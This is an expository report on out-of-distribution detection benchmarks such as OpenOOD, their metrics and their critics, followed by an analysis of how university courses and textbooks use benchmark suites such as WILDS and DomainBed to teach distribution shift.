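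All three scores work on a classifier that is already trained, but other methods change the training. In outlier exposure, for example, the network also trains on a collection of unfamiliar images and learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for those images.

### How the suite defines "unfamiliar"

The nine benchmarks in version 1 of OpenOOD come from three related fields. One benchmark, from anomaly detection, tests whether a method can find defects, such as scratches, in industrial products. Four come from open-set recognition, where researchers split the classes of a single dataset. For example, they might train a model on six CIFAR-10 classes and treat the other four as unfamiliar. The remaining four, from out-of-distribution detection, treat one whole dataset as familiar and other datasets with no overlapping classes as unfamiliar.

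When CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset, the unfamiliar ones form two groups:

- Near-OOD: CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also contain photographs of objects but from other classes.
- Far-OOD: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), textures and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and style.

Datasets usually share some content, so Yang and colleagues had to remove 1,207 TinyImageNet images that showed CIFAR-10 classes and 1,305 scene photographs with overlapping content.

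Near and far are harder to distinguish for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that few objects are clearly remote from all of them. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted ImageNet's unfamiliar datasets by how well existing detectors handled them, rather than by image content as for CIFAR-10. The near group, which the detectors found harder, consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

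Version 1.5 also keeps the unfamiliar classes for training, tuning and testing separate. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the same unfamiliar data that they used for testing, and version 1 let the classes in the outlier training data overlap with those in the test. The new version repeats each training method three times, except on the full ImageNet, whereas version 1 relied on single runs. It has a public leaderboard, and users can evaluate an ImageNet model with a few lines of code. This makes the suite easy to use in coursework, but students who use it this way don't have to decide what should count as unfamiliar.

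### AUROC, FPR95 and rare events

OpenOOD's main metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

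A deployed system has to use a single threshold, and FPR95 measures how well a detector performs at one. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so a lower value is better.

Neither metric measures what share of flagged images are actually unfamiliar, because that also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose 10,000 images reach a classifier and 10 of them are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images flags about 500 of the other 9,990. If the FPR95 is 20%, the detector misses 2 of the 10 unfamiliar images and flags 8. Only 8 of about 508 flagged images, or 1.6%, are then unfamiliar.

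The same detector would seem much better on a benchmark. OpenOOD version 1.5 has 45,000 familiar ImageNet test images and, in SSB-hard, 49,000 unfamiliar ones. At the same rates, the detector would raise 2,250 false alarms and 39,200 correct ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be right. The AUROC and FPR95 are identical in both situations. OpenOOD's third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, but it reflects the mix in the test set, which may be very different from the mix in use.

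The two versions of the suite also define FPR95 in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positive class, as in the example above, while Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues' FPR95 is therefore the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. An FPR95 of 20% would then mean about 2,000 false alarms among the 10,000 images, along with nine or ten correct ones. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

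### What the two versions found

Yang and colleagues compared 35 methods and concluded that the field had made real progress, mostly through simple techniques. KNN averaged an AUROC of 86.9% on near-OOD data and 92.4% on far-OOD data across their four dataset-against-dataset benchmarks, while MSP averaged 81.9% and 87.9%. Methods that required special training generally did no better than scores computed on an already trained classifier. The best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, 93.1%, came from PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures and was not designed specifically for detection.

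Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and found no overall winner. The table gives some of their AUROC results, in percent. ASH removes most of the values in one of the network's later layers and simplifies the rest before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
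| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD data for ImageNet, the four tested methods score within about seven points of each other, and the 2016 baseline beats KNN. The study's highest near-OOD score on ImageNet, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a form of data augmentation. ASH did much worse on vision transformers, a newer type of network, even though they classified ImageNet more accurately than the ResNet-50 in the table.

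The two versions show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of unfamiliar data. On near-OOD data for ImageNet, with the same type of network, KNN beat MSP by 80.8% to 69.3% in version 1, but MSP beat KNN by 76.0% to 71.1% in version 1.5. Version 1.5 had replaced the near-OOD datasets, dropping ImageNet-O and moving iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group. ImageNet-O had put MSP at a disadvantage because its images were selected for having fooled a ResNet-50 with the MSP detector, much as ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Version 1.5 also fixed bugs, so the new datasets may not explain the entire reversal.

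Outlier exposure's near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 changed even more, rising from 76.4% in version 1 to 94.8% in version 1.5, the best in the table. The version 1 score led Yang and colleagues to suggest that extra data might be unnecessary, though they warned that their outlier images were not purely OOD and that most of the methods using them were not tuned for such data. A lecture based only on the first paper and one based only on the second could easily have taught opposite lessons about extra data.

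### Familiar classes under covariate shift

Standard detection tests use familiar images that closely resemble the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* noted that researchers either left covariate-shifted images of known classes out of the test or counted them as out-of-distribution. The paper introduced a full-spectrum setting that counts these images as familiar, so a detector trained on dogs but not apples should accept a blurry photo of a dog and reject a photo of an apple.

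Version 1.5 applies this setting to ImageNet by adding three test sets to the familiar images: 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The unfamiliar images stay the same. Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, not far above guessing. MOS, which arranges classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Many detectors evidently respond to unusual appearance as well as to new classes.

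Zhang and colleagues consider this a defect, because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not consider a blurred dog unfamiliar. Their case is strongest when the classifier would have labelled the blurred dog correctly. But the classifier's accuracy on familiar images also fell from 76.2% to 54.4% once the shifted images were included, so many of the flagged images may have been ones it would have mislabelled. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research in which the detector's main goal is to catch likely misclassifications, whatever their cause. A radiologist might welcome a warning that a scan is too blurred for the model to classify, but a full-spectrum score would count that warning as an error.

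### Another dataset as a stand-in for the unknown

The basic objection to OpenOOD's design is that another dataset is a narrow substitute for everything a model has not seen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge one version of this objection, that early benchmarks used OOD datasets so easy that a detector could do well by picking up superficial differences between collections. A detector that separates colour photographs from white digits on a black background may have learned nothing about new kinds of object. In some older datasets, resizing left visible artefacts that made detection trivial.

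The near-OOD groups address this complaint well. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images, a larger collection, so differences in style give a detector little help. Using several test sets also helps, because a method that depends on one peculiarity is likely to fail on at least one of them. OpenOOD also excludes the datasets with resizing artefacts.

These measures do less to answer the other version of the objection, that someone still has to choose the unfamiliar data. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark, observes that OOD evaluations commonly fix both the familiar and the unfamiliar data in advance. Each unfamiliar dataset in OpenOOD is therefore a listed shift. The model has not trained on it, but the people who design and compare detectors know what it contains.

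Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give evidence that success on one unfamiliar dataset often does not predict success on others. In one experiment, they kept only the features that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of new object classes. Detection improved on that dataset but got worse on Textures and iNaturalist. In another, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and added a third class for "unseen" things, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then classified bottles and cans as unseen, but it did not reliably classify hamsters and mice that way, which are more like porcupines.

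In OpenOOD's results on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score, 88.3%, because its training outliers resembled one of the near-OOD test sets. Its far-OOD score, 81.4%, was below that of several methods that used no outliers. A single test set would not have revealed this difference. Testing on several sets can show that inputs can be unfamiliar in many ways, though it can't show how a detector will handle a kind of unfamiliar input that is missing from all of them.

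### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues also make a more fundamental criticism, which better test sets would not resolve. They argue that most detectors use a classifier that was never trained to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features distinguish the two. If an airplane has some of the same features, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence.

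Scores based on probabilities or logits measure uncertainty about which known class is correct, rather than whether any of them is. Either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure of the label even though the images are familiar. When Li and colleagues used detectors based on these scores to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about a class of striped textures as about familiar images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks, these scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%, meaning the detectors accepted most unfamiliar images.

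Scores based on features have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because its training never required it to tell the two apart. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 53.7%. A better distance measure could not have helped much, because the features largely lacked the information needed to separate dogs from cats.

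Even a perfect model of the familiar data, p(x), can detect unfamiliar inputs less well than a very bad one. The paper shows this with a one-dimensional example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. The detector flags values to which its model assigns low probability. With a perfect model of the familiar data, it flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 86%. If the model's mean is shifted far to the left, the model describes the familiar data very badly, but the AUROC rises to about 92%. This is because the detector now ranks larger values as more likely to be unfamiliar, which is the right rule when the unfamiliar values lie to the right. The best rule depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x), and the numerator cannot be determined from the familiar data alone.

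The argument shows convincingly that some errors will remain however carefully researchers refine these scores, but it gives less reason to abandon them. An AUROC of 90% or more on far-OOD data is useful if the unfamiliar inputs in practice resemble the test data, and Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps. They advise deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or flag it. In one of their experiments, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than ten points, which a project would miss if it reported only detection scores.

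### Vision-language models

When researchers treat one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar, they assume they know what the model was trained on. This assumption is hard to maintain for vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text. CLIP, for instance, classifies an image by comparing it with class names that the user supplies. Its training data probably included images of apples, so an apple is "unfamiliar" only because the word is missing from the user's list.

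In the version 1.5 experiments, CLIP detected far-OOD images substantially better than a classifier trained on ImageNet, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, beat the ImageNet classifier in every detection test once it had a simple classification layer. Zhang and colleagues hesitated to draw conclusions about CLIP because few detectors then worked with it. They planned a version 2 that would cover other tasks, such as language processing, but version 1.5 appears to be the latest release. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, describes a conceptual framework called "generalized OOD detection v2", which is not a version of OpenOOD.

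Researchers have since developed many more detectors for these models. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from detectors that use only images to ones that also use text. One approach, NegLabel, adds words for things outside the known classes, so that a photo of an apple can match "apple" better than the name of any known class.

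In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that scores on conventional benchmarks were so high that recent methods were difficult to compare. They built three harder benchmarks: ImageNet-X for new classes, ImageNet-FS-X for the full-spectrum setting, and Wilds-FS-X, which extends the tests to real-world datasets. All three were difficult for recent CLIP-based detectors, to varying degrees, and again no detector was consistently best.

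Lin and colleagues go further and replace unseen categories with common objects that models have probably learned poorly, either because the object has little to do with the main scene or because it appears in an unusual form. They argue that a model trained on open-ended text has no fixed list of classes, and that outsiders usually cannot inspect its training data. Several image-text models score how well each object matches its image. Objects that all of them mark as OOD form the hard set, those on which they disagree form the simple set, and people then check the selection. Ten leading models did poorly on the resulting 40,000 or so yes-or-no questions, partly because the objects were ones that similar models had already matched badly. The benchmark also scores models on their answers, so a model could do well without ever flagging an input as unfamiliar.

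## What course documents show about the use of benchmark suites

The claim that benchmark suites are the backbone of coursework on distribution shift could be true of lectures, readings or assignments, and it need not be true of all three at once. Courses use suites in four ways:

- Lecture structure: suites supply the headings of a lecture, or the order in which it presents shift.
- Illustration: the lecturer shows a dataset or a score as an example of a point that would stand without it.
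- Assigned reading: students read the paper that introduced a suite.
- Coursework data: students train or test models on a suite's datasets for credit.

The evidence is a purposive sample of syllabuses, slides and assignment sheets, dated 2022 to 2026, from 14 courses that cover distribution shift or robustness. The sample can show that a practice exists and how it works, but not how common it is. It probably overstates how common suites are, because a course that names a suite is easier to find than one that doesn't. Slides also leave out whatever the lecturer said aloud.

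### Suites in lectures

The strongest evidence for the backbone claim is a lecture from CS 182, a deep learning course at the University of California, Berkeley. The slides of *Lecture 16* (2022) have three parts, on characterizing shift, making models robust to it and detecting it. The part on characterizing real-world shift consists entirely of benchmarks. It covers five ImageNet test sets (ImageNet-C, -R, -A and -Sketch, plus Stylized ImageNet), then WILDS, and finally ANLI, a language dataset. To build ANLI, annotators wrote sentences about a given text until a model misjudged how a sentence related to the text.

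The choice of suite also affects how the lecturer teaches remedies. WILDS includes domain labels that a training method can use, so the lecturer leaves the remedies for WILDS to the next lecture. The ImageNet test sets lack such information, and for them the lecturer recommends larger and more varied training data and heavy data augmentation. The lecturer uses "current state of the art" for the type of network with the best results on ImageNet-C, -R, -A and -Sketch, so students who had only this part of the lecture would learn to measure progress by scores on those four test sets.

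In the same slides, though, the lecturer warns students before introducing any benchmark that shift is the norm in the real world and that some users will challenge a model in unpredictable ways. The slide with this warning credits its picture to the San Francisco Chronicle of 9 September 2020, the day wildfire smoke turned the city's sky orange, so the picture presumably shows a change that few developers had planned for.

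After presenting the ImageNet test sets, the lecturer asks whether they represent the shifts practitioners face. The slides then introduce WILDS as an attempt to represent real applications faithfully. The slides don't include the same question about WILDS, even though it leaves out shifts that did little harm and changes that nobody could anticipate from the training data. A student could conclude that a more realistic benchmark is all that is needed to fix an unrepresentative one.

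The lecturer also calls the examples illustrative, because an exhaustive list would take a very long time to present. This is a fair warning about benchmarks, but it may leave the impression that a long enough list would cover the subject, when no list can cover open-ended novelty.

OpenOOD appeared about seven months too late to be included in the part on detection. Students instead learn the general method of training on one dataset and treating any other as anomalous, with example pairs such as CIFAR-10 and a collection of digits. They also learn that accuracy is a poor score for a detector, because if one input in 100 is an anomaly, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

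*Introduction to ML Safety*, an online course from 2022, uses ImageNet variants in a similar way. Its developer, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had led the work on ImageNet-C, -R and -A. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the lecture on "black swan" robustness is about preparing models for extreme events, ideally before they occur. Its examples include those three test sets and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. The term "black swan" is a little odd here, because it refers to an event that surprises everyone, while ImageNet-C has been public since 2019 and is new only to the model. The programming assignment on robustness covers adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that an attacker computes to fool a model, so students see the ImageNet variants as illustrations but don't use them as coursework data.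 The lecture also includes ANLI and the same four augmentation methods as the Berkeley course. The two courses probably share material, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent evidence.

Beery's (2024) *Lecture 17* at MIT gives WILDS a much smaller part, although she co-authored the suite. About half of the slides are on adversarial examples, and only three of the rest cover WILDS. She then turns to other ecological examples. For instance, each fixed wildlife camera records a different mix of species, and forests in different ecosystems differ both in their mix of trees and in how the trees look.

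Earlier in the lecture, Beery criticizes the way people build benchmark datasets, which she says leads models to learn shortcuts. These are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, was more likely to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Ideally, experts would label real-world images to produce a "meaningful benchmark", but in practice researchers scrape images from sites such as Flickr, combine automated labels with crowd workers' labels, and end up with an "easy-to-optimize benchmark".

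Most of her remedies do not depend on a suite either. The one she treats at greatest length is distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst distribution within a certain distance of the training data:

min_θ max_{Q: D(Q, Pₙ) < ε} E_{(x,y)∼Q} [loss(f_θ(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model f, Pₙ is the training sample, Q is a reweighted or altered version of it, D measures the distance between the two, and ε limits that distance. In Beery's example, one group makes up 80% of the population and another 20%. A model that is wrong about half of the minority and never about the majority has an average error of only 10%, so ordinary training can do little to correct errors on the minority. Maximizing over Q puts more weight on the examples that the model gets wrong, so errors on the minority raise the training loss more.

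Unlike a list of test conditions, this approach doesn't require anyone to name the shifts in advance. The model has to handle every Q within the limit. Someone still has to choose D and ε, however, and the method has no guarantee for changes outside that limit.

Beery then suggests domain adaptation, diagnosing failures, and using knowledge of where and when each species is likely to appear. Finally, she advises collecting training data that represent the test domain, which "works better than any algorithm", but this requires knowing what the test domain will contain. The makers of the robot vacuum in her story could not have collected pictures of striped rugs until they knew that rugs mattered.

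The lecture therefore uses WILDS as an illustration, and the argument would hold without it. The required reading that MIT OpenCourseWare lists for the session begins with an introduction to adversarial examples by Aleksander Mądry and Ludwig Schmidt, not with WILDS.

### Suites as assigned reading

*CMSC 491/691 Robust Machine Learning* (Gokhale, 2024), a course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), covers 12 problems in 12 weeks, including domain generalization, adversarial attacks and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy). Gokhale lectures at the first meeting of each week. At the second, students take a quiz on the lecture, and three of them present one paper each.

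The reading list that Gokhale posted online has 40 papers, including the DomainBed paper under domain generalization and the OpenOOD paper under OOD detection. Most students would learn about each of these two through a classmate's 15-minute talk, and the quiz covers the lecture rather than the papers. Suites may have a larger role in the lectures, since the domain adaptation lecture presents both DomainBed and WILDS.

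What students learn from a suite paper depends partly on the papers taught alongside it. Gokhale lists the DomainBed paper after two papers that propose training methods for unseen domains. One of these methods, risk extrapolation, was among the 14 algorithms in the ICLR version of DomainBed, where ordinary training did about as well as the specialized methods. Students who hear the three talks in that order learn about two promising methods and then a reason to doubt the evidence for such methods.

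The reading list includes the 2022 OpenOOD paper, but its doubts about extra training data did not fit the version 1.5 results, which were available by the time of this course. A student who presented the assigned paper without looking for a later one would have passed on an outdated conclusion.

Gokhale's course aims to teach students to score robustness with "Python-based tools and benchmarks", construct a definition of robustness for a given application, assess trade-offs between kinds of robustness, and design ways to identify failures. The project counts for 35% of the grade, and graduate students need an original research hypothesis. Gokhale judges projects by how far students progress from where they started, so a high benchmark score would not be enough.

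Suite papers have a smaller role at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Its course on robust machine learning in winter 2023–24 had 13 lectures, including five on adversarial examples, two on data poisoning and one on distribution shift. The DomainBed paper was one of two supplementary readings for the distribution shift lecture, and the other was a paper on training for the worst-off group. Supplementary readings were strongly recommended in the schedule, but the papers students had to review came from another list.

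A CISPA seminar from the winter before was entirely about distribution shift. *Topics in Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Generalization* (Muandet, 2022) divides the subject into seven areas, including causality, meta-learning, adversarial training and "Benchmark Datasets". Each student chooses an area, studies one or two papers, writes a report and gives a 30-minute talk. Depending on the area chosen, a student could spend the whole winter on benchmarks or might hear about them only from a classmate.

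### Suites as project data

On its own, the schedule of Stanford's CS329D gives no sign that the course uses benchmark suites. Hashimoto opens the course, whose dates fit spring 2023, with a taxonomy of shifts and how they arise. The course then covers covariate and label shift, the theory of domain adaptation, neural methods, causality, worst-case methods, adversarial examples and data poisoning. Students lead nine discussions of research papers, but none of those papers introduced any of the four suites.

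The project counts for half the grade, with 5% for a progress report, 35% for a paper of up to eight pages and 10% for a presentation. Groups of up to three can propose their own research or take a default project, in which they choose a shift problem and a method from the course, implement the method and compare it with a baseline. The default datasets are WILDS and a few standard domain adaptation benchmarks. Students may use any other dataset, but WILDS is one of the easiest to start with.

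Students have to do more than report a score. In the progress report, each group must state the shift problem formally, which requires working out what changes between training and test data. The final paper is graded partly on whether the method suits the problem and whether the group goes beyond applying it to the dataset, for example by investigating why it works or fails. A group might try invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, on the tumour slides in WILDS and get worse results than with ordinary training. The group could presumably still earn a good grade by finding out why.

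Students may not be able to find out why. Each gets $50 of cloud computing credits, and scores on those tumour slides vary by several points between identical runs. A group that can afford only a few runs may try to explain a difference that is due to chance.

The University of Montreal's IFT 3710/6759 is a general course that mainly aims to prepare students for real-world machine learning projects. According to the guidelines in *Projects*, every student joins a team that completes a literature review, a written report and a talk. One of the projects in 2024 used the suite by Koh and colleagues. The 2022 version used the same datasets and has nearly identical text, so the assignment was set more than once.

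A team may use one or more WILDS datasets. It must at least reproduce an existing method and then extend and improve it, and it can also analyse and compare several methods. The sheet explains distribution shift through the two types in WILDS, domain generalization and subpopulation shift. A team could finish the project without any other explanation of distribution shift.

Of the assignments in the sample, this one comes closest to the worry about teaching. The most obvious way to "improve" a method on a benchmark is to raise its score, and the project sheet has no criterion like Stanford's about why a method works or fails. However, the sheet does not reward rank, and the general guidelines include an analysis of results. A good supervisor could easily turn the project into an investigation of one shift. WILDS is only one of the available projects, so many students on the course may never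 use it.

### Courses organized by the cause of the shift

Israel's Technion organizes its *Seminar on Failures Modes in Machine Learning (FAILML)* (2025) around the reasons why data change. The reading list has 24 papers, two for each week after the introduction. Three are on domain adaptation and four are on adversarial examples, topics that the other courses also cover. No paper on the list introduces a benchmark suite.

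The last six papers are about people who respond to a model, or about models that change the data they are used on. In strategic classification, people alter their own data to get a better result. If a bank favours applicants with several credit cards, some applicants will open more cards, and the number of cards will predict repayment less well. In performative prediction, the prediction changes the population it describes. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to take another road.

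The mathematics shows why a suite of fixed files struggles with these cases. An ordinary test estimates a model's average loss on data from a distribution P that does not depend on the model:

Risk(θ) = E_{z∼P} [loss(z; θ)]

Under performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model's parameters θ:

Performative risk(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [loss(z; θ)]

D(θ) is the distribution that results once people use the model. A suite's test data predate the model under test, so they cannot show how the population would react to it. A simulator could generate such data, but only by assuming how people behave. Of the courses in the sample, the Technion's gives the most attention to this type of change, which WILDS deliberately leaves out.

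The seminar also assigns a second student to act as critic for each paper. The critic has five minutes to identify implicit assumptions and hidden weaknesses and to consider the paper in a broader, realistic setting.

The Technion's course outline listed the same 12 topics in spring 2023 and in 2025. For spring 2026, it describes four reasons why training and test data may differ: natural drift, shift that the model itself causes, manipulation by adversaries, and strategic behaviour by self-interested users.

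Each of the four causes can produce changes that nobody has catalogued, although a student could memorize the causes as easily as the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. In a new application, a student who knows the causes can ask who might have a reason to alter the data, while knowing the corruptions helps the student check for specific changes such as fog.

A course that leaves every suite off its syllabus can still rely on evidence from suites, through the experiments in its readings. In one of the seminar's 2025 papers, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduce a training method called Fishr and report a new best result on DomainBed. Another, *Accuracy on the Line*, uses three WILDS datasets and is also on Stanford's discussion list.

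### Syllabuses from 2025 and 2026

Large language models and other generative models take up much of the newer syllabuses. Hongseok Namkoong's course on trustworthy AI at Columbia, *B9145*, which the 2025 slides on rents and sepsis come from, still includes a suite paper. The course spends three weeks on the language of shift, domain adaptation and invariance, with the DomainBed paper as the reading for invariance. The next week covers how developers train large language models, and most of the remaining sessions are about reasoning, uncertainty and deciding which data to collect.

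The University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026), also a course on trustworthy machine learning, has one lecture on covariate shift and one on label shift. The tentative schedule lists no benchmark suite. This is weak evidence that students never encounter one, because Stanford's schedule didn't list one either, but WILDS was among the default datasets for the project.

In a seminar at the same university, Dyer (2026) covers shift in time series, where data may differ between people, devices or recording conditions. Most datasets in the familiar suites contain images, so they are of little use here. The students read a 2025 survey on out-of-distribution data and papers on statistical tests and domain adaptation, and they do projects on real-world time series. One class exercise on network architectures has a leaderboard, so a course can rank results without using the familiar suites.

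Other recent courses treat shift as part of a broader subject. *10718* (2025), a project course at Carnegie Mellon, uses real-world problems to show students the gap between research and practice, including what happens to the assumption that all data come from one unchanging distribution. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Foundation Models* course (spring 2026) covers robustness in the same unit as benchmarks, privacy, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), deployment and effects on society.

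The suites still appear in these newer documents, but the clearest sign of them is a single reading. Benchmarking as a topic may be holding its place in courses better than the individual suites. Beery and Zrnic both taught benchmarking alongside distribution shift in 2026, so they could discuss what a score means before students begin to rely on one.

### How far the backbone claim holds

The table lists the documented uses of suites. An empty cell means the course documents show no such use, although a lecturer may have mentioned a suite in class.

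| Course | Lecture structure | Illustration | Assigned reading | Coursework data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley CS 182, 2022 | Part of one lecture | ImageNet variants, WILDS | | |
| Introduction to ML Safety, 2022 | | ImageNet variants | | |
| Montreal IFT 3710/6759, 2022 and 2024 | | | | WILDS, optional |
| Muandet's seminar, 2022–23 | One of seven areas | | Benchmark papers, optional | |
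| Stanford CS329D, 2023 | | | | WILDS, optional |
| CISPA robust machine learning, 2023–24 | | | DomainBed, supplementary | |
| UMBC CMSC 491/691, 2024 | | DomainBed, WILDS | DomainBed, OpenOOD | |
| MIT 6.7960, 2024 | | WILDS | | |
| Columbia B9145, 2025 | | | DomainBed | |

The claim that benchmark suites are the backbone of teaching about shift is weakest for lectures. Only Berkeley's course uses suites as the main structure for explaining shift, and only in one part of one lecture. Benchmarks are one of seven areas in Muandet's seminar, and the other courses are organized by types of shift, methods, problems or causes. Suites appear more often as illustrations, which a lecturer could replace without changing the plan of the course.

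Suite papers are also a small part of the readings. UMBC lists the most, two out of 40. The DomainBed paper is on three of the reading lists, but the papers that introduced ImageNet-C and WILDS are on none. Lecturers seem to value the DomainBed paper at least partly because its result casts doubt on specialized methods. Students who read it learn that scores depend on how researchers run the comparison, which should make them less likely to rely too narrowly on benchmarks.

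The claim that benchmark suites narrow students' idea of distribution shift is strongest for assignments. At Stanford and Montreal, a suite can supply all the data for a project that makes up much of a student's work on shift. Using a suite is optional, however, and neither university ties grades to leaderboard rank, though some homework at National Taiwan University does. A Stanford group using a WILDS dataset has to consider why its method succeeds or fails, while a Montreal team using the same dataset can meet the minimum requirement by reproducing a method and improving it. If projects do narrow students' idea of shift, the wording of the assignment may matter as much as the choice of suite.

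## How surveys, tutorials and textbooks organize the subject

Students can also learn about benchmark suites from surveys and textbooks, such as one that grew out of a course at the University of Tübingen. A newcomer may well assume that the headings of such a work are the main parts of the subject.

Seven works that a newcomer might use divide the subject as follows:

- Liu and colleagues sort methods of OOD generalization by the part of the learning process they change: how a model represents its inputs, how it gets from the inputs to a label, or which objective it optimizes.
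- Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate five tasks, such as anomaly detection and open-set recognition, and group the methods within each task.
- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, go by the available test data, which may have labels, lack labels or not exist at all.
- Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the Tübingen textbook, arrange their chapter on OOD generalization by learning setting, meaning how the new data differ from the old and what developers know about them in advance.
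- NeurIPS's *Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a tutorial at the 2024 conference, is about one type of shift, in which patterns that hold in the training data break elsewhere.
- Wang and Wang, in the slides for a tutorial on trustworthy machine learning, start from pairs of benchmark datasets and then group methods into families.
- *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with agents that learn by trial and error. It sorts shifts by which component of the agent's situation changes and by how the agent meets the change, for instance after training or while it is still learning.

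None of the seven works takes its main headings from benchmark suites, so any influence the suites have must be at a lower level or in the choice of which topics get a heading.

### What the suites do inside these works

Liu and colleagues cover datasets in the seventh of nine sections, after three on methods and one on theory. A table there lists 14 image datasets or families of datasets and gives a "shift type" for each. The survey initially divides shifts into changes in p(x) and changes in p(y|x), but the types in the table are attributes that the datasets' builders happened to vary, such as colour, angle, background, hospital and style. A student who used the table as a guide to the types of shift would learn a list of examples rather than the general definition given 20 pages earlier.

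The text around the table groups the benchmarks better, by how much control a researcher has over the shift. ImageNet-C and Colored MNIST contain artificial changes to existing images, while PACS and WILDS contain ready-made natural changes. NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in many contexts, lets researchers create shifts of different kinds and sizes by choosing which contexts to hold back and how many examples of each to include.

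Yu and colleagues organize one of the three main parts of their survey around datasets, covering synthetic, image, text and tabular data, and then combined benchmarks such as DomainBed and WILDS. They point out that most image datasets cover only one kind of shift, and they doubt that ready-made attributes and data sources can simulate real conditions well enough.

The survey also covers ways to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels. In one method, average thresholded confidence, a researcher starts with a classifier's error rate on images like those it was trained on. If that rate is 10%, the researcher finds the confidence level below which 10% of those images fall. If 25% of the images from a new hospital fall below the same level, the predicted error rate there is 25%. The prediction fails when a model is confidently wrong, as can happen when a group that was rare in training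 becomes common.

Even these methods depend on benchmarks, because researchers need labelled data to check the predictions. According to *ODP-Bench* (2025), earlier studies used few datasets and rarely included the usual ones for domain generalization and subpopulation shift. The new benchmark has 29 datasets, including PACS, variants of ImageNet and several from WILDS.

The suites take up four of the roughly 100 pages in the Tübingen textbook's chapter on OOD generalization. In a section on benchmarks for domain generalization, Mucsányi and colleagues describe PACS, DomainBed, WILDS, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O one after another. Their definition of domain generalization involves training on several labelled domains, but the three ImageNet sets have no training domains, and ImageNet-O tests whether a model is suitably unsure about unfamiliar classes. The datasets seem to be there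 more because they are well known than because they fit the chapter's scheme.

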